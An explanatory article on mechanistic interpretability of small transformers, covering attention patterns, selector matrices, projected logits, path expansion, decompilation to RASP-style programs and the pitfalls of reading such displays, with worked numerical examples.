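# Visualising intermediate computations in small transformer models

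## What a small transformer computes and what can be displayed

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a score to every token that could come next. A token is one unit of input or output, which is a piece of a word in a commercial chatbot and often a single letter or digit in a research model. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and it underlies most large language models. The network turns tokens into scores through a series of intermediate quantities, which are unlabelled lists of numbers shaped by training. The attempt to label them is called mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as working out what a network computes internally and restating it as an algorithm that people can follow.

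Much of that work consists of making pictures, usually heatmaps, which are grids of coloured cells that each represent one number. Small transformers are good for testing these pictures because they have few enough parts that someone can compare a picture with the whole computation and check whether it is misleading.

### From tokens to logits

Most research on this subject concerns decoder-only transformers such as GPT, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. The model first looks up each token's embedding, the vector it has learned for that token in the vocabulary. Models like GPT-2 add a second learned vector for the position, so "b" in third place starts out different from "b" in second place. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector held at each token position.

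From there on, each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a component can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers interact. This is useful for making displays because the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every component's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) accordingly rewrites the model's final scores as a sum with one term per component.

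Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head first computes a score for a position i that does the reading (the query) and each position j that it could read from (the key):

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · QK · x(j)

Here x(i) is the residual stream at position i and QK is a learned matrix. (Implementations store QK as the product of two thinner matrices and divide the score by a constant, but neither detail matters here.) The softmax function exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the vectors at the positions it reads, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, OV, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. So QK determines where the head attends and OV determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the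 two are completely separable, which limits what an attention display can show.

In each layer, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the attention heads and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. This lets it make sharp decisions, which averaging alone cannot do. In a model trained to sort numbers, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found an MLP that takes an average over several candidate numbers and produces an output that clearly favours the one with the largest share. MLPs are harder to understand than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with them, so they left them out of most of their analysis, and they call this omission a major weakness of their work.

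Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so how much each term in the residual stream's sum counts depends on all the others. Elhage and colleagues ignore layer norm in their algebra. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a fixed constant and then check whether the model still gives the same answers, which it does for some trained models but not for others.

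Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the last residual stream vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### How small is small

The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed have at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, but a full-sized vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Unlike those models, the ones Huang and colleagues studied include MLPs, and their vocabulary is much smaller. They have one, two or four layers and a residual stream between 16 and 256 numbers wide, and the smallest has one layer with one head. Each learns a single task, such as naming the more common digit in a string of 0s and 1s, or the most frequent letter in a string of letters from a to z. "Small" in this literature therefore means roughly one to four layers, often with a vocabulary of a few symbols, and there is no agreed limit on the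 number of parameters.

Elhage and colleagues start with the simplest transformers because modern models are too large and complex to analyse directly, and patterns found in simple models may recur in bigger ones. Small vocabularies also make tables easier to display. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a table that relates every token to every other has about 2.5 billion entries. With the 26 letters and four special markers of the most-frequent-letter task, it has 900, few enough to fit on a page. A toy task has a known right answer for every input, so a researcher can generate as many test strings as needed and catch a wrong explanation. However, success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a short program of the kind they extracted from small models, though parts of it might.

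### Variables and three ways to display them

Plotting the residual stream directly would show very little, because the individual numbers in the vector have no particular reason to mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust all the matrices that read from or write to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

People want to see intermediate variables, which are quantities between input and output that have a stated meaning, such as the previous token or a count of each letter so far. Huang and colleagues build theirs from two starting variables, each a vector with a single 1. One marks which token is at a position, and the other marks which position it is. Multiplying the token vector by the embedding matrix and the position vector by the matrix of position embeddings, then adding the results, gives the initial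 residual stream. The computation is unchanged, but the token variable has one labelled entry per token, while the residual stream might have 256 unlabelled ones.

An attention pattern is the most direct display of what a head does on a given string. It is a grid of the weights the head assigns, with a row for each reading position and a column for each position read. Each row adds up to 1, and the area above the diagonal is blank because no position reads from later ones. The pattern may change when the input does.

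A selector matrix depends only on the model's weights. It is a table that scores every possible value of the query variable against every possible value of the key variable. For a head that compares letters with letters, the rows and the columns are both the alphabet. Researchers compute the table by multiplying the embedding matrices into QK. For a particular string, they can look up the entries for its letters and arrange them by position, which gives a grid of raw scores called a selector. A head may have several selectors, such as one comparing letters with letters and another comparing positions with positions. The head adds them, and softmax turns the total into the attention pattern. The word "selector" comes from RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's, but its usage there is slightly different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural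 Networks* (2026) matches RASP's selectors with attention matrices themselves, and Bau Lab's *RASP* describes a true-or-false test that picks out the entries.

Projected logits show content, whereas the other two displays show location. Researchers map an intermediate vector to the vocabulary and look at which tokens get high scores. For a raw vector, the map is usually the unembedding matrix, and applying it layer by layer to a large language model is called the logit lens. For a labelled variable, the map is a projection matrix that combines all the steps between that variable and the logits. The scores change with the input, but the projection matrix is another fixed table, with a row for each entry of the variable and a column for each output token.

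| Display | What it depends on | Rows | Columns | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | weights and input | reading positions (queries) | positions read (keys) | weights from 0 to 1, each row adding up to 1 |
| Selector matrix | weights only | possible query values | possible key values | scores of any size |
| Projected logits | weights and input | positions in the input | tokens in the vocabulary | scores of any size |

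Layouts vary. Huang and colleagues, for instance, put input positions on the horizontal axis of their variable plots and tokens on the vertical axis.

### The most frequent letter in "a b b"

Take a vocabulary of two letters, a and b, and a transformer with one layer, one head, no MLP, no layer norm and no position vectors. Suppose someone sets its weights by hand so that it outputs the most frequent letter. The residual stream has four numbers per position. The embedding puts the current letter in the first two, so that a starts as (1, 0, 0, 0) and b as (0, 1, 0, 0), and the last two are empty space for the head to write in. QK is all zeros. OV copies the first two numbers into the last two. The unembedding reads only the last two, sending the third number to the logit for a and the fourth to the logit for b. (If it read the first two as well, the current letter would get an extra vote,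 and on "b b a" the model would wrongly answer a.)

Now run it on "a b b" and look at the last position. All the scores are 0, softmax makes the weights equal, and the attention row is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. The head averages one a and two b's:

1/3 · (1, 0) + 1/3 · (0, 1) + 1/3 · (0, 1) = (1/3, 2/3)

That pair is a histogram showing each letter's share so far, and it is the intermediate variable that determines the answer. The residual stream at the last position now holds (0, 1, 1/3, 2/3). The projection matrix is the identity, which leaves the histogram unchanged, so the logits are 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b, and b is the more likely output, with a probability of about 58%. A larger multiple of the identity would raise that probability without changing which letter is more likely. Huang and colleagues scale such matrices by 10,000.

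| Position | Letter | Attention row | Histogram (a, b) | Higher logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | (1, 0) | a |
| 2 | b | 1/2, 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | tie |
| 3 | b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) | b |

The attention pattern alone doesn't show what the head outputs. QK ignores the letters, so every three-letter string produces the same last row, whether it is "a a a" or "a b b". If the plot for "a b b" has the letters printed along its edge, the reader can add up the thirds and get 2/3 for b. But that sum assumes that the head copies letters faithfully, which depends on OV, and the pattern doesn't include OV. If OV swapped a and b, the grid would be identical but the model would output the least frequent letter. If OV were zero, the head would do nothing, and the grid would still look the same. If OV made every a ten times larger, the head would write (10/3, 2/3) for "a b b", and a would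 score higher than b. Ferrando and colleagues make the general point that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

The selector matrix here is a two-by-two grid of zeros. It does not contain the histogram either, but it shows that the head spreads its attention evenly on every string of every length. An even attention row on one input is not enough to show this. On "b b b", for example, any head that scores letters purely by identity spreads its attention evenly, however strongly it would prefer a to b if both were present. To see the histogram, one has to display the variable itself or its projected logits, together with the projection matrix that sends a's share to a and b's share to b.

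Training can produce much the same solution. From a trained model with one layer and four heads, Huang and colleagues extracted a three-line program for the most-frequent-letter task. It averages all the tokens evenly, projects the average with a diagonal matrix, and applies softmax. Bakalova's web article *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which has the same title as the paper, explains that the averaged variable holds a count for each token, so the token with the highest value is the answer. Unlike the hand-set version, the trained model's inputs include markers at the start and end of the string. The average counts these markers too, so the projection has to leave them out. Otherwise, each marker would tie with the letter on a one-letter string.

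### Whether a display is correct, used and understood

For any of these displays, we can ask whether the arithmetic behind it is correct, whether the model uses what it shows, and whether a reader understands it. These questions are easy to confuse, but a yes to one is no evidence of a yes to the others.

The values in an attention pattern are rarely in doubt, because software can record the weights as the model computes them. Selector matrices and projections through several components take more steps to calculate. Layer norm complicates these calculations, so a table that is exact for a model without layer norm may be only approximate for the same model with it.

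A model can compute a quantity without using it. If we disconnected the unembedding from the last two numbers of the residual stream in the "a b b" model, the head would still compute a perfect histogram, but the histogram would not affect the output. Real models routinely contain quantities like this. When a head in a GPT-2-style model averages tokens, it also averages position vectors with the same weights. Huang and colleagues' exact translation of a one-layer, one-head transformer lists both averages as variables, but their short program for the most frequent letter includes only the average of tokens, because the average of position vectors makes no appreciable difference to the answers.

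Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into observation, which includes visualising weights and activations, and intervention, which means changing something inside the model or its input and seeing what happens. A heatmap alone cannot show whether a component affects the model's behaviour. The usual intervention is ablation, which replaces the component's output with a constant to see whether the behaviour changes. Huang and colleagues remove variables this way on a large scale and measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the reduced program gives the same answers as the original model. They count 90% or more as a success.

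Projected logits are especially likely to misrepresent how the model uses a component's output. Some components affect the model's output mainly through a later head, which transforms what they wrote before it reaches the logits. Huang and colleagues argue that projecting such a component's output directly onto the vocabulary shows a side effect of the direct path, so the interpretation is illusory. This can happen even when the multiplication is correct and the top tokens are plausible.

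Elhage and colleagues ask whether they "fully understand" one-layer models without MLPs, since their algebra leaves nothing about the algorithm unexplained. They compare such a model to a giant linear regression, or to a large database that someone knows how to query. This is a kind of understanding, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in their head. A two-by-two grid of zeros is easy to take in, but trained weights are rarely so tidy. Even in a small model, someone has to decide whether a faint stripe in a heatmap is part of the algorithm or left over from training. Huang and colleagues use a test to make part of that decision. They swap in a clean matrix, such as the identity, and keep it if the program's answers still match the original model's closely enough. The test measures how well the program fits the model, but only experiments on readers can establish whether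 people draw the right conclusion from the cleaned-up heatmap.

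## What the weights determine exactly and what they leave open

If a transformer has no layer norm or MLPs, anyone with its weights can rewrite its logits exactly as a sum of terms, each following one route from input to output. Elhage and colleagues derived this decomposition for one- and two-layer models, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extended it to GPT-2-style models with position embeddings, MLPs and a simplified layer norm. The decomposition gives selector matrices and projected logits a precise meaning and shows how many of them someone would have to examine before drawing conclusions about a whole model.

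### Expanding a model into paths

A transformer with no layers multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. If E is the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix, the whole model is the table U·E, with one entry for every pair of current token and next token. It can't use earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows any given token.

Now add one layer of attention heads, still without MLPs. The final residual stream is the embedding plus each head's output, and multiplying every part by U gives

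logits(i) = U·E·t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U·OVₕ·E·t(j)

Here t(i) is the token variable at position i, and Aₕ(i, j) is the weight that head h gives to position j when attending from position i. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because it turns a product of layers into a sum of paths. The term U·E·t(i) is the direct path, which skips the heads. In trained models it tends to encode word pairs that more general rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head and involves two token-to-token tables. Eᵀ·QK·E scores how strongly the head attends from one token to another, and U·OV·E gives the effect that attending to a token has on each possible next token.

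The logits are not a linear function of the input, because the attention weights depend on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues isolate this dependence by imagining two runs of the model. The first records the attention patterns, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes its logits linear in the tokens. For a one-layer model of this kind, the attention patterns on a string and the two fixed tables U·E and U·OV·E therefore determine every logit on that string.

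The algebra also explains some of the model's mistakes. Each head's two tables together describe triples made up of an earlier token, the current token and the next one, as in "keep … in mind". One table links "keep" to the current token and the other links it to the next token, but neither links the current token to the next. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained one-layer models. An attention pattern wouldn't reveal them, since attending to "keep" is correct in all four cases.

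In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read a residual stream that includes the first-layer heads' output. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's queries, its keys or the content it moves, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition adds terms to the sum for routes that pass through both heads. The pair behaves like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If each head attends to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head chains with the cube.

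Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, so its scores depend on more than the two tokens being compared. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. It can do this because a head in the previous layer has already stored, at each position, which token came just before. A plot of that earlier head's attention shows that it attends one position back, but not what the stored token is used for.

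Elhage and colleagues tested whether virtual heads mattered in a trained two-layer model by running it several times with its attention patterns frozen. In the first run, they replaced every head's output with zeros. In each later run, they replaced it with the output saved from the run before, which allowed routes through one more head. Routes through two heads reduced the model's error very little, but the researchers expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

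Programming errors can still produce wrong results when the formula is exact. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a diagram of how strongly each second-layer head in the same model reads from each first-layer head. Their software had rearranged a product of matrices in a way that preserves its eigenvalues but not the norm they wanted. The original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

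### Four selector matrices per head

Elhage and colleagues mostly leave positions out of their equations. Huang and colleagues put them in, by writing the initial residual stream as E·t(i) + P·p(i), where P is the matrix of position embeddings and p(i) is the position variable. They also write QK as the product QᵀK of its two thinner matrices. The score that a first-layer head gives to position j is then

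score(i, j) = (E·t(i) + P·p(i))ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·t(j) + P·p(j))

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, each with its own selector matrix.

| Selector matrix | Rows (query) | Columns (key) | A rule it could express |
|---|---|---|---|
| EᵀQᵀK E | tokens | tokens | from a, attend to b |
| EᵀQᵀK P | tokens | positions | from a separator, attend to position 1 |
| PᵀQᵀK E | positions | tokens | from late positions, attend to the start marker |
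| PᵀQᵀK P | positions | positions | attend to the previous position |

Since t and p each contain a single 1, multiplying by them picks out one entry. The score for any pair of positions is therefore the sum of four table entries. The size of the tables doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream, so a model with 256 numbers per position has tables of the same size as a model with 16. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually created one formula for each of those numbers, and the individual formulas had no obvious meaning.

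Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, and a head's token-to-token matrix scores unlike tokens 4 and like tokens 0. The other three matrices are zero. On the string "a b a", the last position scores the three positions 0, 4 and 0. Softmax exponentiates these scores to 1, 54.6 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 56.6.

| Position | Letter | Scores | Attention weights | Averaged token variable (a, b) |
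|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | b | 4, 0 | 0.982, 0.018 | (0.982, 0.018) |
| 3 | a | 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | (0.035, 0.965) |

The matrix favours unlike letters, but at position 1 the head puts all its weight on an a because no other letter is available. The matrix shows the general rule, whereas the attention pattern also depends on which letters are in the string.

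The matrix cannot be recovered from the pattern. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores for the same query, so adding 10 to both entries in a row would leave every weight unchanged. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues warn against comparing QK entries that belong to different query tokens. A heatmap with one colour scale for the whole matrix encourages readers to make that comparison.

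The other selector matrices can also hide the rule. Suppose the position-to-position matrix scores the previous position −4 and all others 0. On "a b a" the two matrices cancel, and attention is exactly even at every position. On "a a b" the scores from the last position are 4, 0 and 0, so nearly all the weight goes to the first a. An even pattern on one string could therefore come from a head with no preferences or from one with two strong preferences that cancel.

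The same matrix entry can have a weaker effect on a longer string. If an a at the end of a string attends to a single b and 55 a's, counting itself, the b gets only about half of the weight, down from 0.965. A rule that looks decisive in the table may therefore fail on inputs longer than those in training. The factor of 10,000 in Huang and colleagues' clean matrices keeps attention concentrated at every length they test. They note that trained matrices often contain large values too.

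### One projected term per path

Call the head's averages of the token variable and the position variable a_tok and a_pos. The head's output is OV·E·a_tok + OV·P·a_pos, so in a one-layer model with one head and no MLP, the logits are

logits = U·E·t + U·P·p + U·OV·E·a_tok + U·OV·P·a_pos

Each variable's projection matrix is the product of the matrices that multiply it. The four sets of projected logits add up to the model's output.

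In the "a b a" example, suppose U·E and U·OV·E are both the identity and the position terms are zero. At the last position, the direct path contributes (1, 0) because the current letter is a, and the head contributes (0.035, 0.965). The sum is (1.035, 0.965), so the logit for a is slightly higher than the logit for b. The head's projected logits are correct, but someone who saw only those would confidently predict b, because they leave out the direct path's contribution.

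Huang and colleagues prove that this construction works at any depth for GPT-2-style transformers in which a linear map can replace each layer norm exactly. Any such model has a program in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, that gives the same outputs for every input and can be computed directly from the weights. The residual stream at each layer is a linear function of the program's variables.

The proof goes layer by layer. The initial stream is already a matrix times the token variable plus a matrix times the position variable. If the stream entering a layer is a sum of this form, possibly with more variables, then each head's score splits into one selector for every pair of variables. The head's averaging is linear, so it can average each variable separately and add the results. The outgoing stream therefore has the same form, with the averaged variables added to the list. After the last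 layer, multiplying by U turns each variable into one projected term.

For one layer with one head and an MLP, the program has 13 lines: four selectors, two averages, one MLP operation, five projections and a final softmax.

The translation is weakest at the MLP operation, which in the theorem is still the original MLP. It takes the sum of all the earlier terms and returns a new vector. The program remains exact, but the new vector has as many unlabelled entries as the residual stream, and the translation does not explain why the MLP returns that vector. Elhage and colleagues note that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP in the last layer is somewhat easier to read, because each of its internal units (neurons) has a fixed effect on the logits. Multiplying the unit's output weights by U gives this effect, but working out when the unit switches on is a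 separate problem.

The construction also assumes that the model adds a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. Most current language models encode position differently, so they have no P, and the selector matrices that contain it would need another derivation.

### When a linear map can replace layer norm

Only layer norm's division prevents the map from being linear, because the divisor changes from one vector to the next. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant, which they can then fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. The theorem requires this replacement to be exact, but in practice they accept a match accuracy of at least 90%.

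Their results show that this is a real restriction. They trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. For the algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, the replacement worked for exactly the models with at least 90% accuracy on strings of 101 to 150 tokens. One two-layer model was trained to copy strings without repeated tokens. Partway through training, it was 99.9% accurate on short strings and 81% accurate on the longest, and it failed the layer norm test. The finished model was 99% accurate on the longest strings and passed.

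The match is looser for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. Five of the models that handled long strings still needed their original layer norm. One of them has a single layer, a single head and 16 numbers per position, and it learned perfectly which brackets can come next when nesting goes at most three deep. The models for maximum depths of two and four did not need their original layer norm. So neither small size nor perfect accuracy guarantees that the exact translation applies. When it doesn't, one can still multiply the matrices and plot the result, but the plot describes a model that behaves differently from the trained one.

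The assumption may be less restrictive if one is willing to alter the model. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to work without normal layer norm, with little loss in performance.

### How fast the number of terms grows

The exact program gets long quickly. Each head makes an averaged copy of every variable it receives, so a layer with four heads turns two variables into ten. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable, which are easier to interpret, but this doubles the number of variables. The split is an approximation, and they check that it preserves the model's answers. In the next layer, every head needs a selector for each pair of variables, so the number of selectors grows with the square of the number of variables.

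A short function counts the lines. With four heads per layer and split MLPs, each extra layer multiplies the number of variables by 10 and the number of lines by nearly 100 once the program is large.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Variables | Lines in the full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |
| 12 | 12 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6.5 × 10³² |

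Huang and colleagues report the counts of 56 and 16,201,616 for two models that they trained to find the most frequent letter in a string. We calculated the other rows with their function. The last row uses the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has only about 124 million parameters. The lines reuse the same weight matrices in different combinations, so the number of lines reflects the number of routes through the model, not how much the model has learned.

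Huang and colleagues avoid writing out every line by first removing any connection between components that has little effect on the model's answers, then expanding only the remaining connections into paths. The theorem guarantees only the long program, but this method may produce a short one, depending on what the model has learned.

### Reading a component that acts through later heads

Direct logit attribution requires less computation. It keeps each component whole and multiplies its output by the unembedding. If layer norm's divisor is held fixed, the components' contributions add up to the logits. In a one-layer model without MLPs, this method captures a head's whole effect on the logits, since there is no other component between the head and the output.

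In deeper models, direct logit attribution covers only a component's direct route to the logits, and leaves out its effects through later components. Suppose an early component writes (1, 0), and the unembedding maps those two numbers to the logits for a and b. The component's direct logit attribution is +1 for a and 0 for b. Suppose a later head also reads this vector with an attention weight of 1, and its OV matrix turns (1, 0) into (−1, 3). The two contributions add up to (0, 3), so the early component's overall effect is to raise b by 3 and leave a unchanged.

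Cases like this motivate Huang and colleagues' objection to direct unembedding. They instead multiply by the later head's OV matrix before applying the unembedding. They criticise many studies for omitting this step and for relying only on how plausible the top tokens look to justify their readings. Other components matter because they affect where a later head attends. Projecting these components onto the vocabulary is irrelevant to that role, so Huang and colleagues look at which pairs of query and key variables produce high scores.

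Their own method also has a gap here. If a path contains an MLP that they can't explain, then a head that mixes several positions, and then another such MLP, they can no longer trace what each position contributed, because applying an MLP to an average generally gives a different result from averaging the MLP's outputs. Their software warns users in such cases.

Their objection is algebraic and doesn't establish how often direct attribution goes wrong in trained models. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) documents one case in detail. The researchers studied a four-layer language model with eight heads per layer, trained on web text and Python code, and tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream at later points. Nearly all of it remained until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote vectors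 in the opposite direction, together typically removing about 90% of it. When the researchers removed the early head's output from the six heads' value inputs, 91% of it remained after that layer's attention heads had run, compared with 12% normally.

Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some components clear space in the residual stream like this, so that others can reuse it. Direct logit attribution therefore overstates how much the early head raises or lowers the logits of certain tokens, because later heads undo much of the change. Across a sample of the model's training text, the six later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect on the gap between the two most likely tokens.

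Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts that made the problem obvious. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct attribution attributes part of this prediction to the early head. They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, but its attributed contribution to "bottom" barely changed. The head could not have been using the prompt to work out the answer. Four other heads that scored highly on the same prompts did lose their contributions when their inputs changed, so direct attribution was not wrong in every case. The study covers one head in one model and doesn't show how common such erasure is.

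In the full path expansion, the early head's direct route and its routes through the six later heads are separate terms that largely cancel. Each term is correct, but it is a mistake to present any one of them as the head's effect on the answer.

### Different attention patterns for the same task

Selecting a few displays is also a problem when the displays are attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this on strings of brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a model at a time. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a program would normally keep a stack of open brackets and look at the top one. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that resemble this, with the head attending to the last bracket still open. Wen and colleagues asked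 whether a transformer has to work that way.

They analysed two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They proved that such a model can be optimal at every length only if it meets what they call the balance condition. (This requires every bracket to make some contribution to the second layer's output.) A later closing bracket may give different scores to the two brackets in a matching pair that is already closed, but the difference between the opening and closing brackets' scores must be the same for every later closing bracket. The OV matrix can then make the pair's two contributions cancel.

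A closed pair's contributions must cancel because the pair should have no influence on what comes next. If they don't cancel, inserting the same pair into a string over and over makes them accumulate until they outweigh everything else. Layer norm then rescales the total, and the information about which bracket is still open disappears. The right answer still depends on that bracket, so the model must eventually make mistakes.

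The balance condition barely constrains the attention pattern. Wen and colleagues proved that even a model with uniform attention, which attends equally to all positions, can solve the task at any length. For example, each opening bracket can write a vector specific to its type and depth, and its partner can write the negative of that vector. On "( [ ]", the two square brackets cancel and only the vector for "(" at depth one remains. An MLP can recognise this vector and allow ")". Uniform attention adds the vectors, while the OV matrix and the MLP do everything specific to brackets. The model also needs a marker at the start of the string, because otherwise a string and the same string written twice would have identical averages. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate.

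Ordinary training could still favour the stack-like pattern, so Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer models with one head and no restriction on attention. The strings had two types of bracket, at most four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 tokens. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. To measure how much the patterns varied, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the second-layer patterns on one string by summing the squared differences between corresponding cells.

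| Design | Average difference between two patterns |
|---|---|
| Purely random patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |
| Standard model, without position information | 2.27 |
| Standard model, with position information | 2.20 |
| First layer restricted to bracket type and depth | 0.24 |

Two standard models trained on the same task thus had patterns nearly as different as random ones. When the first layer was restricted and its output format fixed, the patterns were much more alike, even though the proof for this kind of model allows great variety. The range of solutions a model could learn is therefore a poor guide to how much trained models will vary. Changing the output format or the learning rate still produced visibly different patterns.

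Some of the variety among the table's 40 entries may also come from different imperfect solutions, rather than different versions of one perfect algorithm. The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had not found the correct procedure. Models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on long strings. When models were penalised during training for changing their predictions after closed pairs were added to the front of a string, they violated the condition less and became more accurate.

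An attention pattern can also look meaningful when it isn't. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, and it reached over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads appeared to pick out closing brackets or brackets of one type, as one might hope to see in a model that has learned bracket structure. But the model can copy without using the heads, because the residual stream already carries each token from the input to the output at its own position.

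They also prove that setting selected weights to zero in a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can approximate any smaller transformer. Two models can therefore do completely different things and still share any one weight matrix that someone chooses to inspect, so a matrix can't identify the model's behaviour without the matrices around it. The proof uses large random networks to show that such pairs exist, and it doesn't show that matrices in trained models are usually uninformative.

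It may still be possible to understand a transformer from its weights, and Wen and colleagues say explicitly that their results are compatible with working out the circuit inside a particular model. For example, Huang and colleagues trained a model on strings with one type of bracket nested at most four deep. The program they extracted from it attends evenly to every position, so a plot of its attention would be the same for all strings of a given length. But the averaged token variable contains the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. A table of the MLP's inputs and outputs shows that the MLP allows a closing bracket when there are more opening brackets than closing ones, another opening bracket when the difference is less than four, and the end of the string when the two are equal. The MLP can convert the shares back into counts because the start marker occurs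 once. The models for maximum depths of two and twelve give opening and closing brackets unequal weights, but they compute variants of the same algorithm.

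## Tests on models whose intermediate variables are known in advance

Researchers don't know in advance which intermediate variables an ordinarily trained model computes, so a wrong reading of a heatmap can go unnoticed if it looks plausible. If they choose the variables first and build a transformer to compute them, they can check the heatmap against those variables. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

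### Writing a transformer as a program

The variables usually come from a program in RASP, the language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. RASP has element-wise operations, which change the value at each position without looking at any other position, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, it has two operations that together do the work of an attention head. *Select* compares every query with every key and returns a selector, a grid of trues and falses. *Aggregate* takes each row of that grid and averages the values at the positions marked true. To reverse "hey", for instance, a program selects the position at the opposite end of the string and copies the letter it finds there. (Positions in RASP can read later positions as well as earlier ones.)

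Averaging discards the number of positions a head has selected, so RASP has to count them indirectly. Suppose the string starts with a marker, §, and a head attends evenly to the marker and to w other positions. If the value it reads is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, the average is 1/(1 + w), from which an element-wise operation can recover w. An average of 1/4, for example, means that the head selected three positions besides the marker.

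Weiss and colleagues' main example is the double histogram, which gives, for each letter in a string, the number of different letters that occur equally often. The program first selects all positions with the same letter and counts them. It then marks the first occurrence of each letter, so that no letter counts twice. Finally, each position selects the first occurrences whose count equals its own, and the number selected is the answer. On "§aaabbccdef" this gives:

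| Letter | Count | First occurrences selected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | a | 1 |
| b or c | 2 | b, c | 2 |
| d, e or f | 1 | d, e, f | 3 |

The final selector compares counts that a head must compute first, so the program needs two layers. It uses three heads in total.

Weiss and colleagues then trained a transformer on the task with a penalty whenever its attention patterns departed from the program's selectors. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention heatmaps look much like the selectors. Models trained the same way to sort a string or rank letters by frequency also reached at least 99% accuracy. These results show that a transformer can learn the program's attention patterns, but the penalty steered training towards them.

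Without the penalty, the match was less reliable. A model that learned to count each letter, with a marker at the start, had the same attention pattern as the program. A model that learned to reverse strings matched only in part. Its second-layer head attended to the opposite end of the string, exactly as the program does. The program measures the string's length by attending evenly to every position in the first layer, but the model's first-layer head favoured the last position. The model was still 99.99% accurate, so it presumably computed the length another way.

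The sorting models departed further from the hand-written program, which needs two layers. One-layer models sorted with an average accuracy of 99.0%, and their attention was fairly even. Weiss and colleagues think these models counted how often each symbol occurred and worked out the sorted string from the counts, which is possible when the alphabet is fixed. Checking their heatmaps against the two-layer program would have wrongly suggested that the heatmaps were faulty, because a program is a reliable reference only for a model that runs it.

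### Compiling a program into weights

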